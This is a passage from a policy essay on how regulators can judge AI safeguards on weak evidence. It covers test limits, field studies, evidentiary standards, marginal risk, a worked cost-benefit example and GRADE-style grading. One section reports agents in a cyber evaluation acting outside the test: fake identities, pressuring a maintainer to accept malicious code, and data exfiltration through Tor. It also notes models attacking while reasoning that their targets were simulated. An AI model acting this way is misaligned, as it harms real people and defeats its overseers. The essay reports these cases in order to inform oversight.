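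Cheating on a capability test makes a model look more capable than it is, so a regulator might demand safeguards against an ability the model lacks. A model that recognises a safety test may look safer than it is, which could lead the regulator to make the opposite mistake and require too few safeguards. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### Agents that acted outside the test

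In late July 2026, several agents in one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations took action against real people. Their task was to find a piece of protected data in a simulated company network. The Institute had given them internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do. According to the Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

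In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents followed. On the morning of 28 July, the Institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The Institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

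The Institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive people online, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

The incident does not show how often models behave this way in ordinary use, because the public does not get these models with the filters off. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the evaluation in simulation to check whether the model had simply taken the whole internet for part of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that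 an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

A model can behave better than others in one test and worse in another. GPT-6 Astra behaved far better than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI planted opportunities to cheat in hacking exercises. But in September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in its own later simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

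After the incident, the Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of each run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in the Institute's cyber tests, and staff now have to justify it each time.

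Cutting off internet access makes the tests safer for everyone outside them but less like a real attack. An agent with no connection can't download a tool it needs, so testers cannot see what it would have done with one. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that security specialists disagree about this. Some argue that sealing models off makes it harder to understand what they can do. Dan Lahav, whose testing company Irregular had let models onto the internet through misconfigurations, wants certain models to have controlled access to realistic online environments. The Institute is building such controls, which might, for example, let an agent fetch software but not post messages. A regulator comparing scores from before and after the change should check what internet access each test allowed.

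### Safeguards that are on in one product and off in another

A company can sell the same model in several products with different safeguards, so a test of one product may not apply to another. On 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the Institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The Institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and warned that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on. The results are good evidence of the models' capabilities, but they don't show how well the public versions resist misuse.

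It can be hard to establish even which safeguards were active during a test. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which about a third of Claude's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. If Anthropic is right, the figure may be too high for people who use the website, but it could still apply to voters who use another company's app built on that interface.

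### Rare harms and missing comparisons

Some of the harms that worry governments most happen too rarely for a count to show whether a safeguard works. Suppose that a catastrophe would happen once in 20 years on average, and that a safeguard halves the rate. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is then e^(−0.25), or 78 per cent, without the safeguard and e^(−0.125), or 88 per cent, with it, so five years without one is weak evidence that the safeguard works. A record without catastrophes would have to last about 120 years to be 20 times more likely with the safeguard than without it.

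Researchers can count events more common than catastrophes, such as serious attempts to get weapons instructions. They then have to assume that fewer attempts mean fewer catastrophes, which may not be true if people try elsewhere.

Even for common harms, it is hard to tell whether a safeguard reduced them without a comparison group. Developers often release a new model and its new safeguards to everyone at once. When companies added protections in 2025 to models that might have helped someone make a biological weapon, no similar group of users had the same models without the protections. If no attack follows, the protections may have worked, the models may have been less useful to weapon-makers than the companies feared, or nobody may have tried.

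### What field evidence could show

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site as its authors' own view, proposes testing systems throughout their life, not only before release. It also recommends balancing standard tests with ones adapted to local languages and uses, training qualified examiners who can explain results to non-specialists, and giving different tests to the companies that build models and the companies that deploy them. Its last step is to involve industry, governments, academics and civil society from around the world in designing the tests. These steps would give regulators a better idea of how a safeguard performs in use. They would not show how many people blocked by a safeguard succeed elsewhere, or what would have happened without it. Researchers need to study harm in the field to find that out.

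Staged release means giving a system to a small group first and watching what happens. It can reveal problems that tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic added a 24-hour review before deploying Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, yet the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Staged release does not by itself measure how much harm a safeguard prevents, because the first users are usually staff or trusted customers. If a company chose the early group at random, it could compare that group with the people still waiting.

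A before-and-after comparison counts harms on either side of a safeguard's start date. Suppose confirmed frauds involving one chatbot fall from 200 a month to 120 after it gets a new filter. Something else may have changed in the same month, so researchers also look at a similar chatbot with no new filter, where frauds fall from 180 to 150. If the first chatbot had followed the same trend, it would have had about 167 frauds a month, so the filter's estimated effect is about 47 fewer frauds a month, not 80. Even this estimate would be too high if some blocked fraudsters moved to the second chatbot and raised its count.

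Incident counts are much more useful when researchers also know how much use the incidents came from. Fifty incidents in 10 million agent sessions is a rate of five per million, while 60 incidents in 30 million sessions is two per million, so the count can rise while the system gets safer. Kale and colleagues cite an American reporting centre that received 7,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation in 2023–2024 and more than 440,000 in the first half of 2025. Researchers cannot tell from these counts alone how much of the increase came from more abuse and how much from more detection and reporting. Reporting duties can provide incident counts, but someone also has to provide data on use. Even a reliable rate shows only whether harm is becoming more or less common, not why, so it cannot show whether a particular safeguard helped.

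A randomised trial is the clearest way to find out whether a safeguard causes a change in outcomes, because chance decides who gets the safeguard and the groups should otherwise be alike. A company could not ethically give a random half of its users unfiltered help with nerve agents, but it could randomly assign users to one of two filters that it has good reason to think adequate, or test whether an extra approval step stops AI shopping agents from paying scammers. It would still see only what happened on its own service, unless it could follow users elsewhere or match them to outside records such as fraud reports.

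Trials also need many people when the harm is uncommon. If one user in a million suffers a harm and a safeguard halves that rate, a trial would need about 47 million users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The largest chatbot companies have enough users, though most others do not.

Developers can measure some effects of a safeguard after deploying it. Anthropic monitored a month of real traffic to find out how often its newer filters refuse harmless requests, which is one of the filters' drawbacks and something the company can observe on its own service. The filters' benefit is much harder to observe, because it consists of crimes that other people did not commit because of them.

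## Whether to act before the evidence is in

Field evidence on a safeguard can take years to collect, and for the rarest harms it may never exist, so governments have to decide whether to act without it. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most capable models write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, writing that the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". He also said that the government should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting to protect the public. A government can follow both principles only if it can get good evidence about a catastrophe before one happens, and people disagree about how far that is possible.

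### The case for a high standard of evidence

In the same month, seventeen academics argued for restraint in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They did not define "highly committal", but the phrase fits rules that cost a lot or are hard to reverse.

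They wanted governments to act, and asked for more research on AI risks, more openness from developers, and an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with monitoring of real use. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a model gaining a specific ability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a condition will arise might still agree on what to do if it does.

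An article in the AI policy publication Transformer notes that this blueprint resembles the "if-then commitments" that most large AI companies have promised to develop. For example, if a model could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to ensure that a determined person could not extract that advice. No restriction applies until a test shows that the model has the ability. The article also gives a reason to write such rules early. If a legislature waits for the test result and then takes 24 months to pass a law, the law may come too late.

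A high standard of evidence is hardest to apply to harms that have not happened yet, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, because direct evidence would come only from the harm itself. The blueprint from Bommasani and colleagues would let a dangerous ability trigger a response, so a laboratory test could be enough, but they do not specify how strong the result would have to be. Good evidence of a risk does not show that a particular safeguard reduces it, so a regulator choosing a safeguard needs evidence about both the risk and the safeguard's effect.

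### Limiting conduct and requiring process

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the right standard of evidence depends on the kind of rule. In their terms, "substantive" rules limit what developers can do with their AI systems, and "process" rules limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is process. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that a government needs process rules more when it knows less, because such rules can make developers find things out and report them.

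They illustrate this with rules that apply above a certain development cost or amount of computing power. Both are poor measures of danger, so the threshold will catch some harmless systems. If the rules banned the sale of those systems, the mistake would be expensive, and the government would need a careful cost-benefit analysis first. If the rules only required developers to register them, a few companies would do unnecessary paperwork and the government would learn who was building large systems.

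Casper and colleagues also doubt that waiting will produce balanced evidence, because some harms are much easier to study than others. It is fairly easy to train a model not to insult a group of people, but the same model may still make subtler biased associations that few tests detect. A good record can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions helped engineers to discount warnings before the 1986 disaster. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies bias the evidence through their role in research, although Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found little support for the idea that companies capture American regulators through public comments alone.

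Critics object that process rules are also a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that the burden is much lighter than that of substantive rules, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take the most demanding steps on their list, such as risk assessments and staged deployment. This is a good answer for those three companies, but it is weaker for a small developer with no compliance staff. Casper and colleagues also give no measured costs, so their claim that the burden is lighter needs evidence too.

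Another objection is that the information might lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues agree that it might, but only if it persuades the people who make those decisions, and they find it hard to see why a democracy should be protected from information about what it is consuming. Their reply is convincing if the reports are informative, but a company cannot report how many crimes its filter prevented if it has no way of knowing. Process rules work better for getting developers to share what they know than for answering questions nobody has studied.

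The two kinds of rule can also be hard to tell apart. A duty to run an output filter limits how a company offers its chatbot, but it also stops the company from offering an unfiltered one. Most of the 15 evidence-seeking objectives that Casper and colleagues propose are duties to document and report, but the list also includes labelling AI-generated content, for example with watermarks. That would require a specific safeguard whose effect is uncertain. So a regulator who calls a rule "process" still has to ask how burdensome it is, how easily it could be withdrawn and how much evidence it would produce.

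The two groups later moved closer together. In July 2025 all seventeen academics who had asked for a high standard, with three new co-authors, wrote that policymakers facing the evidence dilemma should not remain idle. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Casper and colleagues would count most of these measures as process regulation. The remaining dispute is over how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what developers may build or release.

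### Marginal risk as a reason to wait

Some opponents of new rules, such as Casado (2024) in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, argue that governments should keep the existing regulatory regime until they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that would gain from lighter regulation of AI companies, but the record of earlier warnings about AI gives the argument some support. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models were later used for years with what Casado describes as minimal effects on the threat landscape. Many also expected faked videos to skew the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado found no meaningful example of this.

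Casado uses "marginal risk" to mean a new class of risk that needs a fundamentally new policy. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which is any risk a system adds. Even if AI only caused many more frauds of a familiar kind, a rule against them might do more good than harm.

The evidence has also changed since 2024. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that there was more evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. That July, AI agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests took unsanctioned actions against real people. These cases make the marginal risk harder to dismiss as hypothetical, although they do not show how large it is.

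Casado's argument is weakest where it treats an unmeasured risk as a reason to leave the rules alone, because the risk could turn out to be large. His best reply is that waiting does not leave people unprotected, since existing laws on computer systems already apply to AI, and that badly chosen rules can weaken security, as he thinks back doors in encryption would. This reply is good for harms that existing law can prevent or repair, but much weaker for a pandemic, where suing the developer afterwards would help little.

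Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use. Suppose each new model adds 10 per cent to the harm that AI and other technologies already cause. Each model looks only slightly worse than what came before, but after ten of them the harm is about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰). Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against letting developers justify each open-weight release by comparing it with their last one.

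A baseline without AI would show the growth, but it leaves out the other models that blocked users can switch to. A regulator therefore needs the current baseline, which includes those models, to estimate what a safeguard on one model would achieve, and the baseline without AI to decide whether to act on all the models together.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal risk mainly for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and not for new dangers that AI creates. Even then, it says the increase should be expressed in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some companies' safety frameworks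 already let them reduce their protections if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. A rule that applied to every company would make such reductions harder to justify.

### What counts as evidence

Also in September 2024, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), also recommends concentrating on marginal risk, but it rejects the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. The report accepts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with historical cases because the science of AI testing is young. Its simplest example is that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

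Its best example of modelling comes from the oil industry. In 1968, a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and higher seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. A government that accepted only observed damage as evidence would have had to ignore these forecasts.

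However, scientists understood the physics of bombs and carbon dioxide well. They have no comparable theory of what the next AI model will be able to do, or of how many people will misuse it. The historical cases are a selective sample, because the early warnings about tobacco and oil proved right. A fair comparison would include false alarms such as the one over GPT-2. The California Report acknowledges that no two technologies follow the same path. The best defence of its approach is that some of these methods examine the AI system directly. If testers get accurate weapons instructions out of a model, that is strong evidence about that model, even if the historical comparisons are poor.

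The report also warns that the chance to act may pass. The internet's early designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988, after researchers had warned about computer security for years, a student's program spread to between 5 and 10 per cent of connected machines in a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents, and by the time the internet was a commercial network, its basic weaknesses were very hard to remove. Waiting can therefore make problems harder to fix, but an early rule can be hard to undo for much the same reason, since companies build their products around it.

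### Precaution and its critics

In its usual form, the precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a good enough reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle began in environmental protection and later spread to public health and dangerous technologies, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies it to AI under international law. The paper examines whether the principle requires governments to act or only justifies acting, and what role cost-benefit analysis should play. If it only justifies acting, a government still has to decide whether a particular safeguard is worth having.

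*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) summarises the critics' view that precautionary measures are premature, too restrictive and likely to stifle innovation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the more basic objection that regulation carries risks too, so a government that tried to avoid every possible disaster could neither allow a technology nor restrict it. For instance, a filter on biology questions might stop a criminal but also delay a vaccine. The best reply is to keep precaution for cases where the worst result of acting is much milder than the worst result of not acting. A year with an overcautious filter is unlikely to be as bad as a pandemic, but a permanent filter on all biological research would be harder to defend.

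In a passage from their book *AI Snake Oil* that Casper and colleagues quote, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. They conclude that governments should not act on such estimates. They are right that a precise figure would be unjustified. But a government that declines to act is also judging the odds, even if it never writes down a number. Often it only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the point at which its decision would change.

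### One decision over five years

An invented example shows how to find that point. A regulator is considering a safeguard that costs £10 million a year and has a 40 per cent chance of working. If it works, it prevents £40 million of harm a year, and otherwise it prevents none. The regulator looks five years ahead, weights every year equally, and compares each option with never requiring the safeguard.

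**A permanent mandate.** The safeguard prevents an expected 0.4 × 40 = 16 of harm a year and costs 10, for an expected gain of 6 a year. Over five years, the mandate is worth 5 × 6 = 30.

Under a provisional mandate, the first year is again worth 6, but at the end of it the regulator learns whether the safeguard works. If it does, the regulator keeps it and gains 40 − 10 = 30 in each of the remaining four years, or 120 in total. There is a 40 per cent chance of this, so it adds 48 to the expected value. If the safeguard does not work, the regulator tries to withdraw the rule, but there is a chance L that the rule stays in force and costs 10 a year for four years. The expected loss is 0.6 × 40 × L = 24L, so the provisional mandate is worth 6 + 48 − 24L = 54 − 24L.

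If the regulator waits a year, it gains nothing during that year. Let q be the chance that the year brings clear evidence. With clear evidence, the regulator adopts the safeguard only if the safeguard works, which is worth 0.4 × 120 = 48. Without it, the regulator adopts the safeguard anyway, because it still expects to gain 6 a year, or 4 × 6 = 24 over the remaining four years. Waiting is therefore worth 48q + 24(1 − q) = 24 + 24q.

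The provisional mandate is better than waiting when 54 − 24L > 24 + 24q, which simplifies to L + q < 1.25. If waiting is certain to bring evidence (q = 1), the mandate is better only if a failed rule has less than a 25 per cent chance of surviving. If waiting has less than a 25 per cent chance of bringing evidence, the mandate is better even if a failed rule is certain to survive (L = 1).

People who want a high standard of evidence are mostly worried about L, while Casper and colleagues are mostly trying to raise q. Suppose waiting alone has a 20 per cent chance of producing the evidence (q = 0.2), which makes it worth 28.8. A process rule that raises that chance to 70 per cent and costs 2 in total would increase the value to 24 + 16.8 − 2 = 38.8. The regulator would then do better to adopt the rule and wait, unless L was below about 0.63.

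Delays in legislation make waiting less attractive. If the regulator waits a year for evidence and a new law then takes two more, the safeguard is in force for only two of the five years, and the value of waiting falls by half, to 12 + 12q. A legislature could avoid that loss by passing an if-then law during the first year.

The example favours the provisional mandate by assuming that one year always gives a clear answer. A mandate that covers every company at once leaves no comparison group, so the regulator may learn little. Suppose the chance of a clear answer is only 50 per cent, the regulator keeps the rule if it learns nothing, and L is 0.4. The provisional mandate is then worth 6 + 0.5 × (48 − 9.6) + 0.5 × 24 = 37.2, compared with 44.4 if the answer were certain. Waiting would be better if it had more than about a 55 per cent chance of producing the evidence.

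The 40 per cent is also a guess. Ziosi and colleagues point out that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to highly uncertain safety decisions, and describe an alternative called robust decision making, which tests each option against many plausible futures. A simple version varies the chance that the safeguard works while keeping L and q at 0.5. In this table, a regulator that has waited and found no evidence adopts the safeguard only if it expects a gain.

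| Chance the safeguard works | Permanent mandate | Provisional mandate | Waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −30 | −12 | 6 |
| 20% | −10 | 6 | 12 |
| 40% | 30 | 42 | 36 |
| 60% | 70 | 78 | 64 |

The provisional mandate is worth more than waiting if the chance that the safeguard works is above 25 per cent, so a regulator who can only estimate that chance at between 35 and 60 per cent still knows enough to choose the mandate. At 20 per cent, the safeguard costs more each year than it is expected to save, but the provisional mandate is still worth more than doing nothing because the regulator might discover that the safeguard works.

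The size of the harm matters as much as the probability. If a working safeguard prevented 400 a year instead of 40, a permanent mandate would break even at a 2.5 per cent chance of success rather than 25 per cent. This is why people who expect catastrophes are willing to require unproven safeguards. Their critics are suspicious because anyone can justify a rule by imagining a large enough disaster. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence of the harm's size as well as its likelihood.

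### When harm cannot be undone

A regulator who waits a year can lose more than that year's expected gain, the only loss considered so far, because some harm continues after the year ends. If someone extracts instructions for a weapon and posts them online, a filter installed later cannot remove every copy.

Suppose a first year without a working safeguard also causes damage of K that no later rule can repair. Imposing either mandate now has a 40 per cent chance of preventing that damage, so each mandate gains an expected 0.4K, while waiting gains nothing. The provisional mandate is then better than waiting when 54 + 0.4K − 24L > 24 + 24q, or L + q < 1.25 + K/60.

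If K is 30, the limit rises from 1.25 to 1.75. If K is above 45, the limit is above 2, and L + q cannot reach it because L and q are each at most 1. The provisional mandate is then better than waiting, even if the failed rule could never be repealed and waiting was certain to bring evidence. A K of 45 is only slightly more than the 40 of ordinary harm that a working safeguard prevents in one year, so the lasting damage does not have to be catastrophic for the mandate to be the better choice.

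Mandates can also do lasting damage. A small developer that closes because of the cost may not reopen when the rule is repealed. Suppose that adopting the safeguard causes permanent damage of 20, whether or not it works. Waiting avoids this damage only if the regulator learns during the year that the safeguard fails, which has a probability of 0.6q. With q at 0.5, waiting reduces the expected damage by 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 6, which cancels the gain from having the rule in the first year. The regulator therefore has to consider irreversible harm from mandating the safeguard as well as from waiting.

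In this example, AI systems stay in use without the safeguard while the regulator waits. A government could also slow their spread. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a company that learns about a technology both by expanding its use and by letting time pass. Expansion is irreversible in the model, so it may spread something dangerous, while waiting delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does.

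Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows does so because it values the option to stop, and in their model society also gains from that caution. The proof assumes that a regulator can measure how far the technology has spread and enforce the cap, and it does not establish what the cap should be for AI. In the example here, a cap could reduce the lasting damage K while the regulator looked for evidence, but people would have to wait longer for the technology's benefits.

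## How to recommend a safeguard on weak evidence

A government that isn't ready to require a safeguard can recommend it. If the advice proves wrong, companies can stop following it without waiting for a legislature to repeal a law. But official advice affects what companies spend money on, so readers need to know what it is based on and how good the evidence is.

### Where official lists come from

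Governments have drawn their lists of AI safeguards from what leading companies already do, what experts judge promising, and what tests show.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* relied mainly on company practice and expert opinion. The government published it in October 2023, a few days before hosting an international summit on AI safety. It describes nine processes, from testing models for dangerous abilities to auditing training data. Some companies were already using some of the practices, while academics and civil society groups were still discussing others. The government called the list a "potential menu", did not rank the processes, and warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. The list was never policy, and it is now mainly useful as a record of what people thought promising in 2023.

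Company practice is good evidence that a safeguard is feasible and that at least one company can afford it, but poor evidence that it prevents harm. A company may adopt a measure because it is cheap, looks responsible or is what competitors do. Even an industry body's report, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), describes the safeguards that the forum's members use or are researching as nascent and documents their known limitations.

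The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put more weight on tests. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) is voluntary guidance on preventing people from using AI models to cause deliberate harm. It advises developers to establish that a safeguard works before relying on it, for example by having specialists attack it. The specialists should know at least as much about the model as a real attacker would. If they have less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer should make their task easier to compensate. NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk the model may pose in use, with a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks.

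AI 800-1 includes a table of example safeguards, such as filtering training data, training models to refuse harmful requests, and releasing models in stages. NIST says that their effectiveness "can vary widely" and that safeguards are often brittle, so developers need evidence that a safeguard works. But the table does not grade the evidence for each one, so developers can't tell from it which safeguards have the most.

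NIST also appears never to have finalized the guidance. It released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends with the close of the second consultation in March 2025.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a newer American list from NIST and two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA, deals with a different problem. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents do things nobody told them to do during training or testing. ("Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI, as Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) explains.) The agencies based the practices on established cybersecurity measures, such as giving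 an agent access only to what its task requires. Experience with ordinary software is a sensible place to start, but the agencies acknowledge that agents raise new problems because they are unpredictable and can act on their own.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) is closer to what a regulator would need. It sets out the evidence for five practices, including training-data filtering and monitoring, and the limitations of each. A regulator would still have to decide what to advise.

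### What agreement among experts can show

When tests are scarce, a government can ask experts. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons, and discrimination. They said whether they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The experts also chose their preferred combinations of up to ten measures.

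Eight measures did best on both questions. The ranges run from the risk on which the fewest experts agreed to the one on which the most did.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
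| Outside assessment of the company's own tests | 63–83% |
| Governance bodies focused on risk | 59–79% |
| Thresholds that halt development or release | 51–78% |
| Input and output filters | 51–84% |

The top three measures were also the ones experts most often included in their preferred combinations. At least 91 per cent of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible.

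Of the eight measures, only filters act directly on what a model receives or produces. Most of the others produce information about risks or let someone outside the company check its work. The survey therefore gives more support to process rules than to most technical safeguards. But an audit or incident report reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. The experts were also told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that competent regulators oversaw it.

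The share of experts who agree that a safeguard is effective also doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. If every expert thinks one safeguard would prevent 10 per cent of some harm, and counts that as effective, agreement is 100 per cent. If half think another safeguard would prevent 60 per cent and half think it would prevent nothing, agreement is only 50 per cent, but the average estimate is 30 per cent, three times that for the first safeguard.

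The 76 opinions also provide less evidence than 76 independent ones would, because experts read the same papers and may make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n experts' estimates is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With 76 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is 76 / 23.5, or about three.

About 80 per cent of the experts Uuk and colleagues chose worked in universities or non-profits. Only six people, or 8 per cent, worked in industry, and they might have known more about what goes wrong in practice. The researchers looked for measures that experts had already recommended for similar risks or that matched standard risk management, so it is not surprising that the experts approved of so many of them.

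The survey is still useful for deciding what to test first. It shows that people who know the field see no obvious technical obstacle to these measures, and the wide range for filters suggests that the value of filters depends a lot on the harm in question. But most of the filter tests described earlier came after the survey, and a regulator should give those tests more weight than the survey when judging whether filters block attacks.

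### How medicine grades its advice

Doctors often have to treat patients before anyone has run a good trial. Many of the organisations that advise them use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* reports that more than 110 organisations have endorsed it. GRADE's central idea is that a panel should rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of its advice.

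*Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* defines GRADE's four levels of certainty by how close the true effect is likely to be to the estimate. With high certainty, a panel is very confident that the two are close. With moderate certainty, they are probably close but could be substantially different. With low certainty, they may be substantially different, and with very low certainty, they probably are. The boundaries between levels are somewhat arbitrary, but they are simple and make the panel's judgement visible.

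Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel then considers five problems that can weaken it. All five apply to AI safeguards:

- Risk of bias: developers run many of the tests of their own safeguards, and may train a model against the same kind of attack they test it on.
- Imprecision: a test may include too few independent attempts to give a reliable failure rate.
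- Inconsistency: the time an expert needs to break a model's safeguards varies enormously between models.
- Publication bias: companies mostly decide for themselves which results to publish.
- Indirectness: the tests count blocked attempts, while the regulator cares about harm. A drug trial has the same problem if it measures cholesterol when patients care about heart attacks.

Almost every AI safeguard would get a low or very low rating for reducing harm simply because the evidence is indirect. A regulator who published only that rating could not distinguish a filter that had withstood thousands of hours of attack from one that nobody had tested. It therefore makes sense to rate AI safeguards separately on how they perform in tests and how much they reduce harm.

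The strength of a recommendation depends on whether the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks. A recommendation is strong if nearly all fully informed patients would choose the treatment, and weak or conditional if most would but a minority with different values would not. Because costs and values also matter, a recommendation can be stronger or weaker than the certainty of the evidence alone would suggest. *Strong Public Health Recommendations from Weak Evidence?* describes a panel on meningococcal disease that made a strong recommendation on one question with very low-quality evidence, but only weak ones on parts of another question with moderate-quality evidence.

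### When weak evidence can support strong advice

Panels should usually avoid making strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence, because if they are unsure of a treatment's benefits and harms, they can rarely be confident that the benefits are greater. But GRADE allows five exceptions, two for recommending a treatment and three for recommending against it, as *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* explains.

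Even when the evidence is weak, a panel may strongly recommend a treatment if it might save patients from a life-threatening condition, or if it seems as good as an alternative and is clearly safer or cheaper. The panel may strongly advise against a treatment if its benefit is uncertain but its harm or high cost is well established, if it is no better than an alternative and may be riskier, or if it might cause catastrophic harm.

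The break-even calculation in the previous section shows why these exceptions make sense. A safeguard is worth having when its chance of working is higher than its cost divided by the harm it prevents when it works. In that example, the threshold was £10 million divided by £40 million, or 25 per cent. If the evidence is so weak that the regulator can only put the chance of working between 10 and 60 per cent, the right choice depends on where in that range the true chance lies, so the regulator should make at most a conditional recommendation.

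If the safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent £400 million of harm when fully effective, it breaks even at 2.5 per cent effectiveness. The whole range is above that point, so the regulator can strongly recommend the safeguard without knowing much more about whether it works. This corresponds to the exception for life-threatening conditions. If the safeguard would prevent only £40 million of harm and costs £30 million, it breaks even at 75 per cent. The whole range is then below the break-even point, so the regulator can strongly recommend against the safeguard, much as a panel would with a treatment of uncertain benefit and known high cost.

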